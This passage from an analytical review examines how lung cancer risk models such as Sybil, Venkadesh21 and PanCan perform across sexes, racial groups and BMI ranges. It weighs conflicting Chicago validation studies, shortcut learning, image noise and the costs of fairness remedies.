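Sybil's performance differed more between hospitals than between sexes. Its one-year AUC was 0.97 (0.94–0.99) at Brigham and Women's and 0.86 (0.82–0.90) at Massachusetts General, although both belong to the same health system in the same city. Most of the data was not new, because *Sybil* had already used the Massachusetts General scans as one of its outside test sets, and Brigham and Women's supplied only 3,066 of the original 16,375.

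Zakkar and colleagues looked at sex in their Chicago data as well and reported no difference, but with few cancers.

### Three European trials

*External test of a deep learning algorithm for pulmonary nodule malignancy risk* (Antonissen, Venkadesh and colleagues, 2025) is the largest outside test of a nodule model. It compared a deep learning model with the PanCan formula on people's first scans from three screening trials, one in Denmark, one in Italy and the NELSON trial in the Netherlands and Belgium. According to RSNA, the deep learning model's NLST training set is exactly the same size as Venkadesh21's.

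The pooled data had 4,146 participants, with a median age of 58 and a median smoking history of 38 pack-years. They had 7,794 nodules, of which 180 were malignant. The table gives the AUCs for the pooled data and for a harder subset of nodules between 5 and 15 mm.

| Nodules | Cancer diagnosed | Deep learning | PanCan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (180 malignant) | within 1 year | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| | within 2 years | 0.96 | 0.94 |
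| | during screening | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 5–15 mm (129 malignant) | within 1 year | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| | within 2 years | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| | during screening | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The differences are significant for the 5–15 mm nodules. In the pooled data, they are significant only for cancers diagnosed within two years. At a cut-off that caught every cancer diagnosed within a year, the deep learning model left 68.1% of the benign 5–15 mm nodules unflagged, compared with 47.4% for PanCan.

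Men made up 78% of the participants. Neither the abstract nor RSNA's account gives results by sex or ethnicity, so a model could have done clearly worse for women without these figures showing it. If women had malignant nodules at the same rate as men, they had about 40 of the 180. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, a comparison of the sexes would then have an 80% chance of detecting an AUC gap of about 0.08, such as 0.94 against 0.86, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller gap.

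False alarms would be better to test, since benign nodules are plentiful. PanCan2b's specificity at the 6% threshold was 0.08 lower for women than for men in the NLST. Women probably supplied about 460 of the 2,086 benign nodules in the European 5–15 mm subset, and a gap of 0.08 there would be about three standard errors if the nodules were independent. The example scans published with the study include one of a 50-year-old woman with a harmless 19 mm nodule, which had a PanCan score of 32.7% and a deep learning score of 4.7%. With PanCan2b's weight for sex, the same findings in a man would score about 21%. Both PanCan scores are far above the 6% threshold, but for smaller nodules the difference would decide who is called back early.

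The European data may never be useful for checking gaps by ethnicity, because trials of this kind often recorded little about it. The evidence that Venkadesh21 has low sensitivity for Black participants in the NLST therefore still comes from the same 28 malignant scans.

### Two tests of Sybil in Chicago

The outside evidence on race comes from two studies of Sybil, the model that showed almost no racial gap in Gaur and colleagues' test. Both were of patients at UI Health, the University of Illinois's hospital system in Chicago, but their results conflict.

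Zakkar and colleagues ran Sybil there to see how a model trained on mostly White participants would do in a mostly Black population. Their full article appeared in *JCO Clinical Cancer Informatics* in February 2026. The table's intervals use Hanley and McNeil's formula, as if every set of images were independent. The table omits years 2 and 4 because the published counts of malignant images for White and Black patients add up to more than the total.

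| Cancer within | AUC, White (malignant images) | AUC, Black (malignant images) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.97, 0.93–1.00 (28) | 0.74, 0.68–0.80 (91) |
| 3 years | 0.79, 0.72–0.86 (62) | 0.68, 0.63–0.73 (136) |
| 6 years | 0.78, 0.71–0.85 (70) | 0.65, 0.60–0.70 (160) |

The one-year gap of 0.23 is more than three times the largest gap Gaur and colleagues found for any model. Zakkar and colleagues report a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁹ after Bonferroni correction. They also note that Sybil did about as well for White patients in Chicago as for White participants in the NLST, and conclude that the drop in Chicago was mostly related to race, not newer scanners.

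The other study looks like a direct contradiction. Mary Pasquinelli, who directs UI Health's lung screening programme, presented it at the World Conference on Lung Cancer in September 2025. *Sybil AI Model Demonstrates Strong Performance in Predicting Lung Cancer Risk* (Behrman, 2025) reports that her team tested Sybil on 2,092 people's baseline scans and found an AUC of 0.94 at one year and 0.79 at six years. Participants were 62% non-Hispanic Black, 16% non-Hispanic White, 13% Hispanic and 4% Asian. The results "remained strong" among Black participants and when cancers found in the first three months were excluded, but neither Behrman nor ecancer's *Study validates AI lung cancer risk model Sybil in predominantly Black population* (2025) gives an AUC for any group or a confidence interval.

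The overall AUC still shows roughly how well Sybil must have done for Black participants, because it is the average, across cancers, of the share of benign scans given a lower score. Suppose Black participants had 62% of the first-year cancers, in line with their share of the participants. Even if Sybil had ranked everyone else's cancers perfectly, an overall AUC of 0.94 would require an average of at least 0.90 for Black participants' cancers. With an average of 0.74, the overall AUC could not have been above 0.84. (These averages compare each cancer with benign scans from all participants, so they are not quite the AUC within the group.) The two studies' results therefore conflict, not just their authors' descriptions of them.

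#### Why the two studies might differ

| | Hospital records (Zakkar) | Screening programme (Pasquinelli) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Aged 50–80 with a record of smoking and a suitable CT | Enrolled in lung screening |
| Images tested, one-year score | 4,092 sets from 1,104 people | 2,092 baseline scans |
| Cancers | 119 malignant image sets within one year | 68 people, followed for 0 to 10.2 years |
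| Share Black | 70% of image sets | 62% of people |
| One-year AUC | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Six-year AUC | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The two studies probably had different kinds of patients, though some people may well be in both. Zakkar and colleagues searched hospital records for people with a history of smoking, of whom 8.1% had lung cancer, compared with 3.3% in Pasquinelli's screening group, which is close to the NLST's rate. The higher rate suggests that many of the patients in the records study had come to the hospital because something was already wrong. Li's nine cohorts showed that Sybil does much worse on nodules from ordinary care than on screening scans. If Black patients in the records study more often had a scan for a symptom or a known nodule, that would lower their AUC. Zakkar and colleagues' tables do not break the scans down by the reason they were done.

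There are also far fewer independent cancers than malignant image sets. Zakkar and colleagues counted every processed version of a scan as a separate set, as they did in their NLST analysis, and the typical patient in the records study had one scan but five sets. The 28 malignant sets from White patients may come from only six to eight people, and the 91 from Black patients from about 18 to 25.

Versions of one scan are nearly identical, so the design effect is close to the number of sets per person. With 3.7 sets each, the standard error almost doubles, and the one-year gap of 0.23 has an interval from about 0.09 to 0.38. The uncorrected p-value rises to about 0.001, and would be about 0.006 with five sets each. A gap remains, but the evidence for it is much weaker than a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁹ would indicate.

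Even this may be optimistic, because the formula works badly with six or eight people. Zakkar and colleagues also report the original Sybil's results for the roughly 30% of patients they set aside to test a retrained model. Its one-year AUC was 0.59 for Black patients, based on 28 malignant sets, and 1 for everyone else, based on six. The number of malignant sets for everyone else stays at six at every horizon from one to six years, so they could all belong to one or two people. The claim that Sybil worked as well for White patients in Chicago as in the NLST depends on very few White patients with cancer.

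Diagnosis codes are another weak point. Zakkar and colleagues counted a patient as having lung cancer if the hospital's records contained a code for it, partly because 10% to 15% of UI Health's lung cancer patients have radiation treatment without a biopsy. An oncologist checked the positive cases, but nobody could check the negative ones in the same way, and a patient diagnosed at another hospital would count as cancer-free. The Boston team removed scans taken after a diagnosis, but Zakkar and colleagues don't mention doing so. If those scans stayed in, some images labelled malignant would show lungs after surgeons had removed the tumour.

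Wrong labels would have to be extremely common to explain the result on their own. Suppose Sybil's true one-year AUC was 0.92 for Black patients, and its AUC on the mislabelled images was 0.5, no better than guessing. To bring the average down to 0.74, about 43% of the malignant labels would have to be wrong, while the labels for White patients stayed nearly perfect. That is hard to believe. A smaller share of wrong labels, combined with a different mix of patients, is a more plausible explanation.

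The records study's handling of follow-up affects the later years most. Zakkar and colleagues excluded image sets without a cancer diagnosis if the follow-up period ran past 16 March 2024, when their records ended. This removed 1,888 of 5,980 sets for the one-year score and 4,884 (82%) for the six-year score. They kept malignant sets however recent they were. The benign images for the six-year score therefore all date from before mid-March 2018, while the malignant ones can come from any year up to 2024, perhaps from newer scanners. The share of malignant images rises from 2.9% at one year to 21% at six.

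The jump itself does not affect the AUC, but a difference in scanners between the two kinds of image could. The rule affected both races about equally, since 23% of the remaining six-year sets from White patients and 22% of those from Black patients were malignant. The rule is a reason to distrust the six-year figures, but it does little to explain the racial gap.

#### How much weight each study can bear

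Pasquinelli's study used one scan per person from people who came for screening, which is closer to how a clinic would use Sybil, but it is reported in much less detail. CHEST Physician's *AI tools like Sybil poised to improve lung cancer screening, risk prediction* cites only a conference abstract for it. Pasquinelli's team belongs to the Sybil Implementation Consortium, a group of hospitals and MIT that wants to bring the model into clinics and includes some of Sybil's developers. These ties are a reason to want the numbers for each group, though they don't make the result wrong.

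Pasquinelli told CHEST Physician that the data suggest Sybil is "race- and ethnicity-agnostic". The study is too small to show that. If White participants had cancer at the average rate, they had about 11 of the 68 cancers and Black participants about 42. At the six-year AUC of 0.79, the gap in AUC between the two groups would have a standard error of about 0.09, so the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it were 0.26 or more. The study does suggest that Sybil works well for Black people in a screening programme, which is a more useful finding than equal performance across groups.

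The low AUC in the records study is probably due largely to how the data were put together. The result is still worth keeping, because hospitals may well run Sybil on patients like these. The quickest way to settle the cause would be to take the people who are in both studies, keep one scan for each, and check whether the two teams gave them the same label and score.

### Hispanic and Asian patients

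Neither Chicago study gives a usable result for Hispanic or Asian patients. The records study found 1,170 Hispanic and 210 Asian patients before excluding those without suitable scans. All 119 of its malignant image sets at one year came from White or Black patients, so nobody could calculate an AUC for Asian patients. Hispanic patients can be of any race, so some of those image sets may have come from them. Zakkar and colleagues checked ethnicity but reported a difference only for BMI.

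Of the 2,092 participants in the screening programme, about 270 (13%) were Hispanic and about 84 (4%) were Asian. At the average cancer rate, there would have been about nine cancers among the Hispanic participants and three among the Asian participants. With three cancers, one badly ranked cancer scan could lower the AUC by as much as 0.33.

Sybil has also been tested in Asia. In its developers' test on 12,280 scans from Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan, it had a one-year AUC of 0.94 (0.91–1.00). Its concordance index over six years was 0.80 (0.75–0.86), against 0.75 (0.72–0.78) on the NLST test scans. This index is the chance that, of two people, the one who develops cancer sooner has the higher score. The Korean study by Lee and colleagues found a similar one-year AUC and a lower six-year one. Sybil can therefore predict cancer risk outside the population it was trained on. But these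 hospitals had no White patients for comparison, and many of their patients had never smoked, so the results cannot show whether Sybil's scores are as accurate for Asian Americans in an ordinary US screening programme as for White participants.

### BMI

Analyses of NLST data found BMI gaps in opposite directions. Gaur and colleagues split participants at a BMI of 25 and found that Sybil's AUC was 0.05 lower in the lighter group, while Zakkar and colleagues split them at 30 and found it was 0.06 lower in the heavier group. In Chicago the gap at 30 was much larger, with a one-year AUC of 0.90 for participants with a BMI below 30 and 0.67 for those at 30 or above.

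The illustration below quantifies the idea that Sybil performs best for people with a BMI between 25 and 30. It assumes that 24% of the cancers were in people with a BMI of 30 or more. The 36% for people with a BMI under 25 is the actual share in Gaur and colleagues' test.

| BMI | Share of cancers | AUC (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 36% | 0.81 |
| 25 to 30 | 40% | 0.90 |
| 30 or more | 24% | 0.80 |

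Splitting this imaginary group at a BMI of 25 gives an AUC of 0.81 for the lighter people and (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.24 × 0.80) / 0.64 = 0.86 for the heavier. Splitting it at 30 gives 0.86 for the lighter and 0.80 for the heavier, a gap of 0.06 in the other direction. The average over everyone is 0.84, which matches Sybil's AUC for nearly all of the NLST test set. The two published gaps are therefore compatible if the AUC is about 0.1 higher for people with a BMI between 25 and 30 than for those on either side.

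One other NLST result fits a pattern of accuracy falling at both ends of the BMI range. Sybil's AUC was 0.84 both above and below a body weight of 180 pounds, which for a person of median height is a BMI of 27, near the middle of the range. Splitting there would put one end with lower accuracy on each side and show no gap. This is only weak support, because there would also be no gap if weight made no difference.

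The BMI gaps may instead be due to chance. Zakkar and colleagues' one-year analysis of the NLST had 144 malignant image sets, about two per scan. If a quarter of them came from people with a BMI of 30 or more, the gap of 0.06 would have a p-value of about 0.14 with independent images, and about 0.3 after allowing for the duplicates. The gap at a BMI of 25 in Gaur and colleagues' test was already borderline. If BMI had no effect, two such uncertain gaps in opposite directions would be fairly common.

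The Chicago gap of 0.23 is too large to dismiss in this way, but it comes from the same 119 malignant image sets as the racial gap, and those sets may belong to only 24 to 32 people. If half of the sets came from people with a BMI of 30 or more, one patient in that group with five badly scored sets could lower the group's AUC by as much as 0.08. Zakkar and colleagues say that an analysis with several variables confirmed the BMI finding, but with so few people it would be hard for any analysis to separate BMI from race, or either from the reason for the scan.

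Existing data could settle most of this. For each malignant scan in the NLST, a researcher would calculate *V*, the share of benign scans from people of similar BMI that it outscores. The average of *V* is an AUC, so a curve of *V* against BMI shows where the model does well and badly, with no cut-off to choose:

*V* = *b*₀ + *b*₁(BMI − 27.5) + *b*₂(BMI − 27.5)²

If Sybil does best in the middle of the BMI range, *b*₂ will be negative. If its performance falls steadily as BMI rises, *b*₁ will be negative and *b*₂ will be near zero. Very heavy and very thin people can distort a curve like this, so it would be sensible to check it against a more flexible one. The intervals should come from resampling people.

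Gaur and colleagues' test set is large enough to detect the drop from 0.90 to 0.80 in the illustration. With 581 malignant scans, that drop would be about 3.8 standard errors, or 2.9 after multiplying the standard error by 1.30 to allow for repeated scans. Their code is public, and researchers can apply to the National Cancer Institute for the trial's data. The same curve would also be useful for PanCan2b, because its gap at a BMI of 25 was larger than Sybil's and neither Chicago study tested it.

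## Training data, body features and image quality as causes

Researchers often attribute a real gap to training data, reasoning that a network does worse on groups with fewer training scans. That can't explain Sybil's lower AUC for men, who supplied most of its training scans. It is a more plausible explanation for Venkadesh21's low sensitivity for Black participants, who supplied very few. Researchers could test this explanation by changing the mix of people in the training set and checking whether the gap changes.

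### Training on men only, or on White participants only

McCabe, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Fairness in State-of-the-Art Pulmonary Nodule Detection Algorithms*, ran this kind of experiment on 5,290 scans from SUMMIT, a UK screening study. They used two nodule detectors, the winner of a 2017 Kaggle competition and one from the MONAI software library. A detector locates nodules but doesn't estimate cancer risk, so the results are only indirect evidence about risk models. The detection score is the average sensitivity at seven fixed numbers of false positives per scan.

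They trained each detector on everyone, then on men only, then on White participants only.

| Trained on | Tested on | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Women | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| | Men | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| | White | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| | Asian or Asian British | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| | Black | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Men only | White | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| | Asian or Asian British | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| | Black | 0.36 | 0.52 |
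| White only | Women | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| | Men | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The men-only training set kept SUMMIT's ethnic mix. If that mix had caused the White participants' lead in the first experiment, they should have led again in the second, but Asian participants did best. The women's lead also nearly vanished after White-only training, although that set kept SUMMIT's mix of women and men. (Black participants have identical scores in two experiments, for both detectors, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.)

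The confidence intervals overlapped between groups, and McCabe and colleagues found no clear evidence that unbalanced training lowered detection for either sex or any ethnic group. But their poster does not include scores for women after men-only training, or for Black and Asian participants after White-only training, which would be the most direct test of how leaving a group out of training affects detection in that group.

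Both detectors did best on the most common types of nodule, so having too few training examples of a nodule type may matter more than having too few from a group of people. Detectors could therefore work less well for a group whose cancers are more often of a rare type, even if that group is well represented in the training data.

### Retraining in Chicago

After Sybil did poorly on Black patients in their Chicago hospital records, Zakkar and colleagues tried two ways to fix this. In the first, they built a small network that used Sybil's one-year score, the patient's age, and whether the patient was Black. They trained 100 copies on NLST data, giving Black participants more weight to match their share of the Chicago patients. They kept the ten copies that did best on a random tenth of the Chicago patients and tested those on the rest.

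The AUC rose by 0.01 to 0.02 for Black patients, but for White patients it fell by 0.10 in years 2 to 6. Zakkar and colleagues suggest that the NLST and Chicago data differ too much, or that race is linked to other clinical factors. Chance may also have contributed, since fewer than 20 of the White patients may have had cancer.

The cause of the small gain for Black patients is largely unclear. The race input is the same for every Black patient, so on its own it can't change how they rank against each other. The network could improve the ranking only by combining age with Sybil's score better. It had no access to the scan, so it couldn't recover anything Sybil had missed.

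The second fix was a hybrid model that combines Sybil's score with seven clinical variables. Zakkar and colleagues retrained it on 70% of the Chicago patients and tested it on the other 30%. Among Black patients, its AUC was 0.67 at one year and 0.74 at six years, compared with 0.59 and 0.56 for Sybil alone. In their abstract, they report AUCs of 0.70 to 0.87 for all patients, but the yearly AUCs in the manuscript range only from 0.70 to 0.79.

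This shows that a model fitted to local patients can do better on other patients from the same hospital. It doesn't show that Sybil failed because its training set had too few Black participants, for several reasons:

- Zakkar and colleagues left Sybil's image network unchanged, so that it wouldn't adapt to the hospital's own scanners. The gain came from the clinical facts and how the model weighted them.
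- They compared the retrained hybrid with Sybil alone, which mixes the effect of adding clinical facts with the effect of local training. Testing a hybrid trained only on the NLST on the same held-out patients would separate the two.
- The hybrid may have learned quirks of the hospital, as Zakkar and colleagues acknowledge. They call for a test on a similarly diverse group of patients from somewhere else.

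The test also had little chance of detecting harm to other groups, because it included so few cancers in patients who were not Black.

Sybil performed well in the same hospital system's screening programme, where most participants were Black, according to ecancer. This is evidence against the training-data explanation. To test the explanation directly, researchers would have to retrain the image network on several equally sized datasets with different shares of Black participants, then test every version on the same outside patients.

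### What a network can tell about the body

Gaur and colleagues point out that Sybil's developers could use the model to classify a participant's sex, height, weight and smoking status accurately from a whole-chest scan, and suggest that Sybil's performance gaps by sex and height may come from shortcut learning.

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no sound connection to the disease. *ShortKit-ML*, which describes software for detecting shortcuts, gives chest drains as an example. A drain is a treatment, so a model that uses it to recognise a lung condition may miss the condition in untreated patients.

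Sex and age are harder to judge because they can affect the risk of disease. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) count a model's use of such a feature as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. They tested for this with models that detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays.

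They first measured how much the models had learned about age by freezing a trained model's internal features and training a small add-on to predict the patient's age from them. Its average error was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the average age and 6.4 years for a network built to predict age. So the model had picked up some information about age without being trained to.

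Brown and colleagues next trained 125 versions of the model, rewarding some for carrying information about age and penalising others for it. If the model uses age as a shortcut, the versions that carry more information about age should have larger gaps between age groups. They found a weak correlation (0.22), which rose to 0.67 when they altered the training data so that patients with fluid were about 11 years older than those without. When they balanced the ages, they found no significant correlation.

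The experiment also shows why a model's ability to predict a feature doesn't prove that it relies on that feature. Brown and colleagues compared versions that predicted age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of age in versions trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on the altered data. In a separate skin model, performance on acne varied widely with age and the model carried a lot of information about age, but changing how much it carried did not significantly change the gap.

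Sybil's ability to predict sex is weak evidence about the cause of its sex gap. Adding a fixed amount to every man's score would not change the AUC for either sex. To cause the gap, a shortcut would have to change how men rank against each other, for example by raising the scores of tall men regardless of their cancer risk.

Such a shortcut would have to be strong to explain the gap between women and men. If the log-odds of malignant and benign scans follow bell curves of equal width, an irrelevant feature would have to add random variation almost 0.9 times as large as the existing spread of the scores to lower the AUC from 0.88, the figure for women, to 0.81, the figure for men. Height could contribute to the gap but seems unlikely to explain it alone.

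### Editing the scan

*Auditing Sybil* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2026) tested what Sybil responds to by using a generative model to replace nodules in scans with healthy-looking tissue. Two radiologists who examined 40 small cubes of scanned tissue did little better than chance at telling edited from real. The score that remains after removing every nodule must come from the rest of the image.

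This remaining score tended to rise with the patient's age in both datasets (p = 0.05 and p = 0.027), so Sybil probably picks up signs of age. In many confirmed cancers, removing the nodules from the scan hardly changed the predicted risk. In one scan without cancer, electrodes stuck to the chest accounted for half of the predicted risk. If patients in one group wear such equipment during scans more often, perhaps because they are sicker, their false alarm rate could be higher.

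Sobieski and colleagues also inserted nodules at many positions in 12 scans. Malignant nodules raised Sybil's score less near the edge of the lung, where adenocarcinoma, the most common lung cancer, usually grows. This weakness is unlikely to explain Sybil's lower AUC for men, because adenocarcinoma makes up a larger share of lung cancers in women.

They did not compare men with women or test for BMI, but their method could do both. A researcher could insert the same nodules into scans of many men and women and compare how much the scores rise. Because the nodules would be identical, a smaller rise in men would show that Sybil responds differently to men's scans, regardless of which cancers men tend to have.

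Venkadesh21 examines only nodules and showed no sex gap, so Gaur and colleagues suggest that this approach may help to prevent one. This fits the shortcut explanation, but the two models also differ in design and in what their developers trained them to predict.

### Noise in scans of larger people

A CT scanner measures how many X-rays pass through the body. The number falls exponentially with the thickness of tissue:

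*N* = *N*₀*e*^(−*μL*)

*N*₀ is the number of X-rays sent in, *L* is the thickness, and *μ* is about 0.19 per centimetre for soft tissue at typical CT energies. An extra 4 cm of soft tissue therefore lets through only 47% as many X-rays. The random error in the measurement is proportional to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number that get through, so it grows by about 46%. Low-dose scans start with fewer X-rays, so their random error is already higher before this increase.

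Scanners can compensate by raising the dose for larger patients, but this may not be enough. *AI Denoising Significantly Enhances Image Quality and Diagnostic Confidence* found that, in a type of CT used during liver procedures, images of overweight and obese patients were significantly noisier than those of normal-weight patients, even though the machine adjusted its dose automatically.

Ortlieb, Labani and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Morphotype on Image Quality and Diagnostic Performance*, studied how image noise affects what radiologists find. They gave 170 patients an ordinary chest CT and a second one at a 93% lower dose, with the same tube current for everyone. Two radiologists rated the low-dose images as worse when the patient's BMI was higher (correlation −0.33), but neither BMI nor sex significantly affected how well they found nodules. Emphysema was the only type of finding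 they detected less well.

Noise measured in the windpipe did not rise with BMI either, and Ortlieb and colleagues think the scanner's noise-reduction software may be the reason. Only 35 of their patients had a BMI of 30 or more, so they could have missed a moderate effect. They also cite a study of 202 patients by Messerli and colleagues that did find an effect. Radiologists in that study found 92.6% of nodules in patients with a BMI of 25 and 84.9% in those with a BMI of 35, so the share they missed roughly doubled.

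Both studies tested whether people could find nodules at doses below those of ordinary screening. Neither tested whether noise changes a model's risk score. Sybil's scores change with other scan settings, so an effect of noise is plausible.

Noise should make a model perform worse as BMI rises. That would fit the lower AUC that Zakkar and colleagues found at a BMI of 30 or more, which they suggest could be due to a thick chest wall or compressed lungs. Noise can't explain why all three models raised more false alarms among people with a BMI under 25, or why PanCan2b had a lower AUC for them. Researchers could test the effect of noise separately from other factors linked to body size by adding artificial noise to thin participants' scans and scoring them again.

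### Remedies and their costs to other groups

Collecting more scans from Black participants would help, whatever the cause of the gap, but it is slow, so Gaur and colleagues suggest oversampling in the meantime. This means training the network more often on nodules from Black participants, slightly altered each time.

Venkadesh21's training set had 1,249 malignant nodules, so each of the 56 malignant scans from Black participants would have to count roughly 20 times for the group to have the same weight as the rest. The network could easily memorise those few cancers, and it would learn nothing about kinds of cancer missing from them. Reweighting would also give less weight to everyone else's scans, which could lower the network's accuracy for those participants.

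Gaur and colleagues also suggest separate models for men and women, but this would divide the cancers available for training. Of Sybil's 1,444 malignant training scans, 840 would go to the men's model and 604 to the women's. Sybil already works better for women, and their new model would be trained on fewer than half of the malignant scans. The men's model would also have fewer cancers to learn from, so it would do better only if men's scans differ enough from women's for specialised training to make up for the smaller training set.

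Adversarial training penalises a network for carrying information about a feature such as sex. Brown and colleagues used it to remove information about age from models trained on X-rays. In their original data, this made the models slightly fairer but lowered their overall performance. In data they had altered to exaggerate the link with age, it roughly halved the fairness gap with little loss of performance. When they removed information about race from models that detect an enlarged heart, some versions became fairer and performed as well as before.

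Removing a feature can also discard useful information. Sybil may need signs of age to estimate risk well, and body size is partly related to sex and emphysema. If the sex gap doesn't come from a shortcut, adversarial training could lower Sybil's accuracy for women without helping men.

Training that narrows some performance gaps between groups can widen others. AuntMinnieEurope's *Fairness-aware training improves pneumonia AI performance across sexes* describes models with an AUC of 0.882 for men and 0.837 for women. Developers combined sex-balanced sampling with adversarial training, which narrowed the differences in performance and kept the overall AUC at 0.864. But sensitivity improved more in men than in women, so the gap in sensitivity widened.

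Gaur and colleagues also propose a simpler option, which is to average the scores of a nodule model and a whole-lung model. They could test this without training a new model, because they already have Sybil's and Venkadesh21's scores for the same 5,911 scans. The average would probably have a smaller sex gap than Sybil alone, but it could miss a larger share of cancers in Black participants than in White participants, since both models had lower sensitivity for Black participants at the stricter cut-off.
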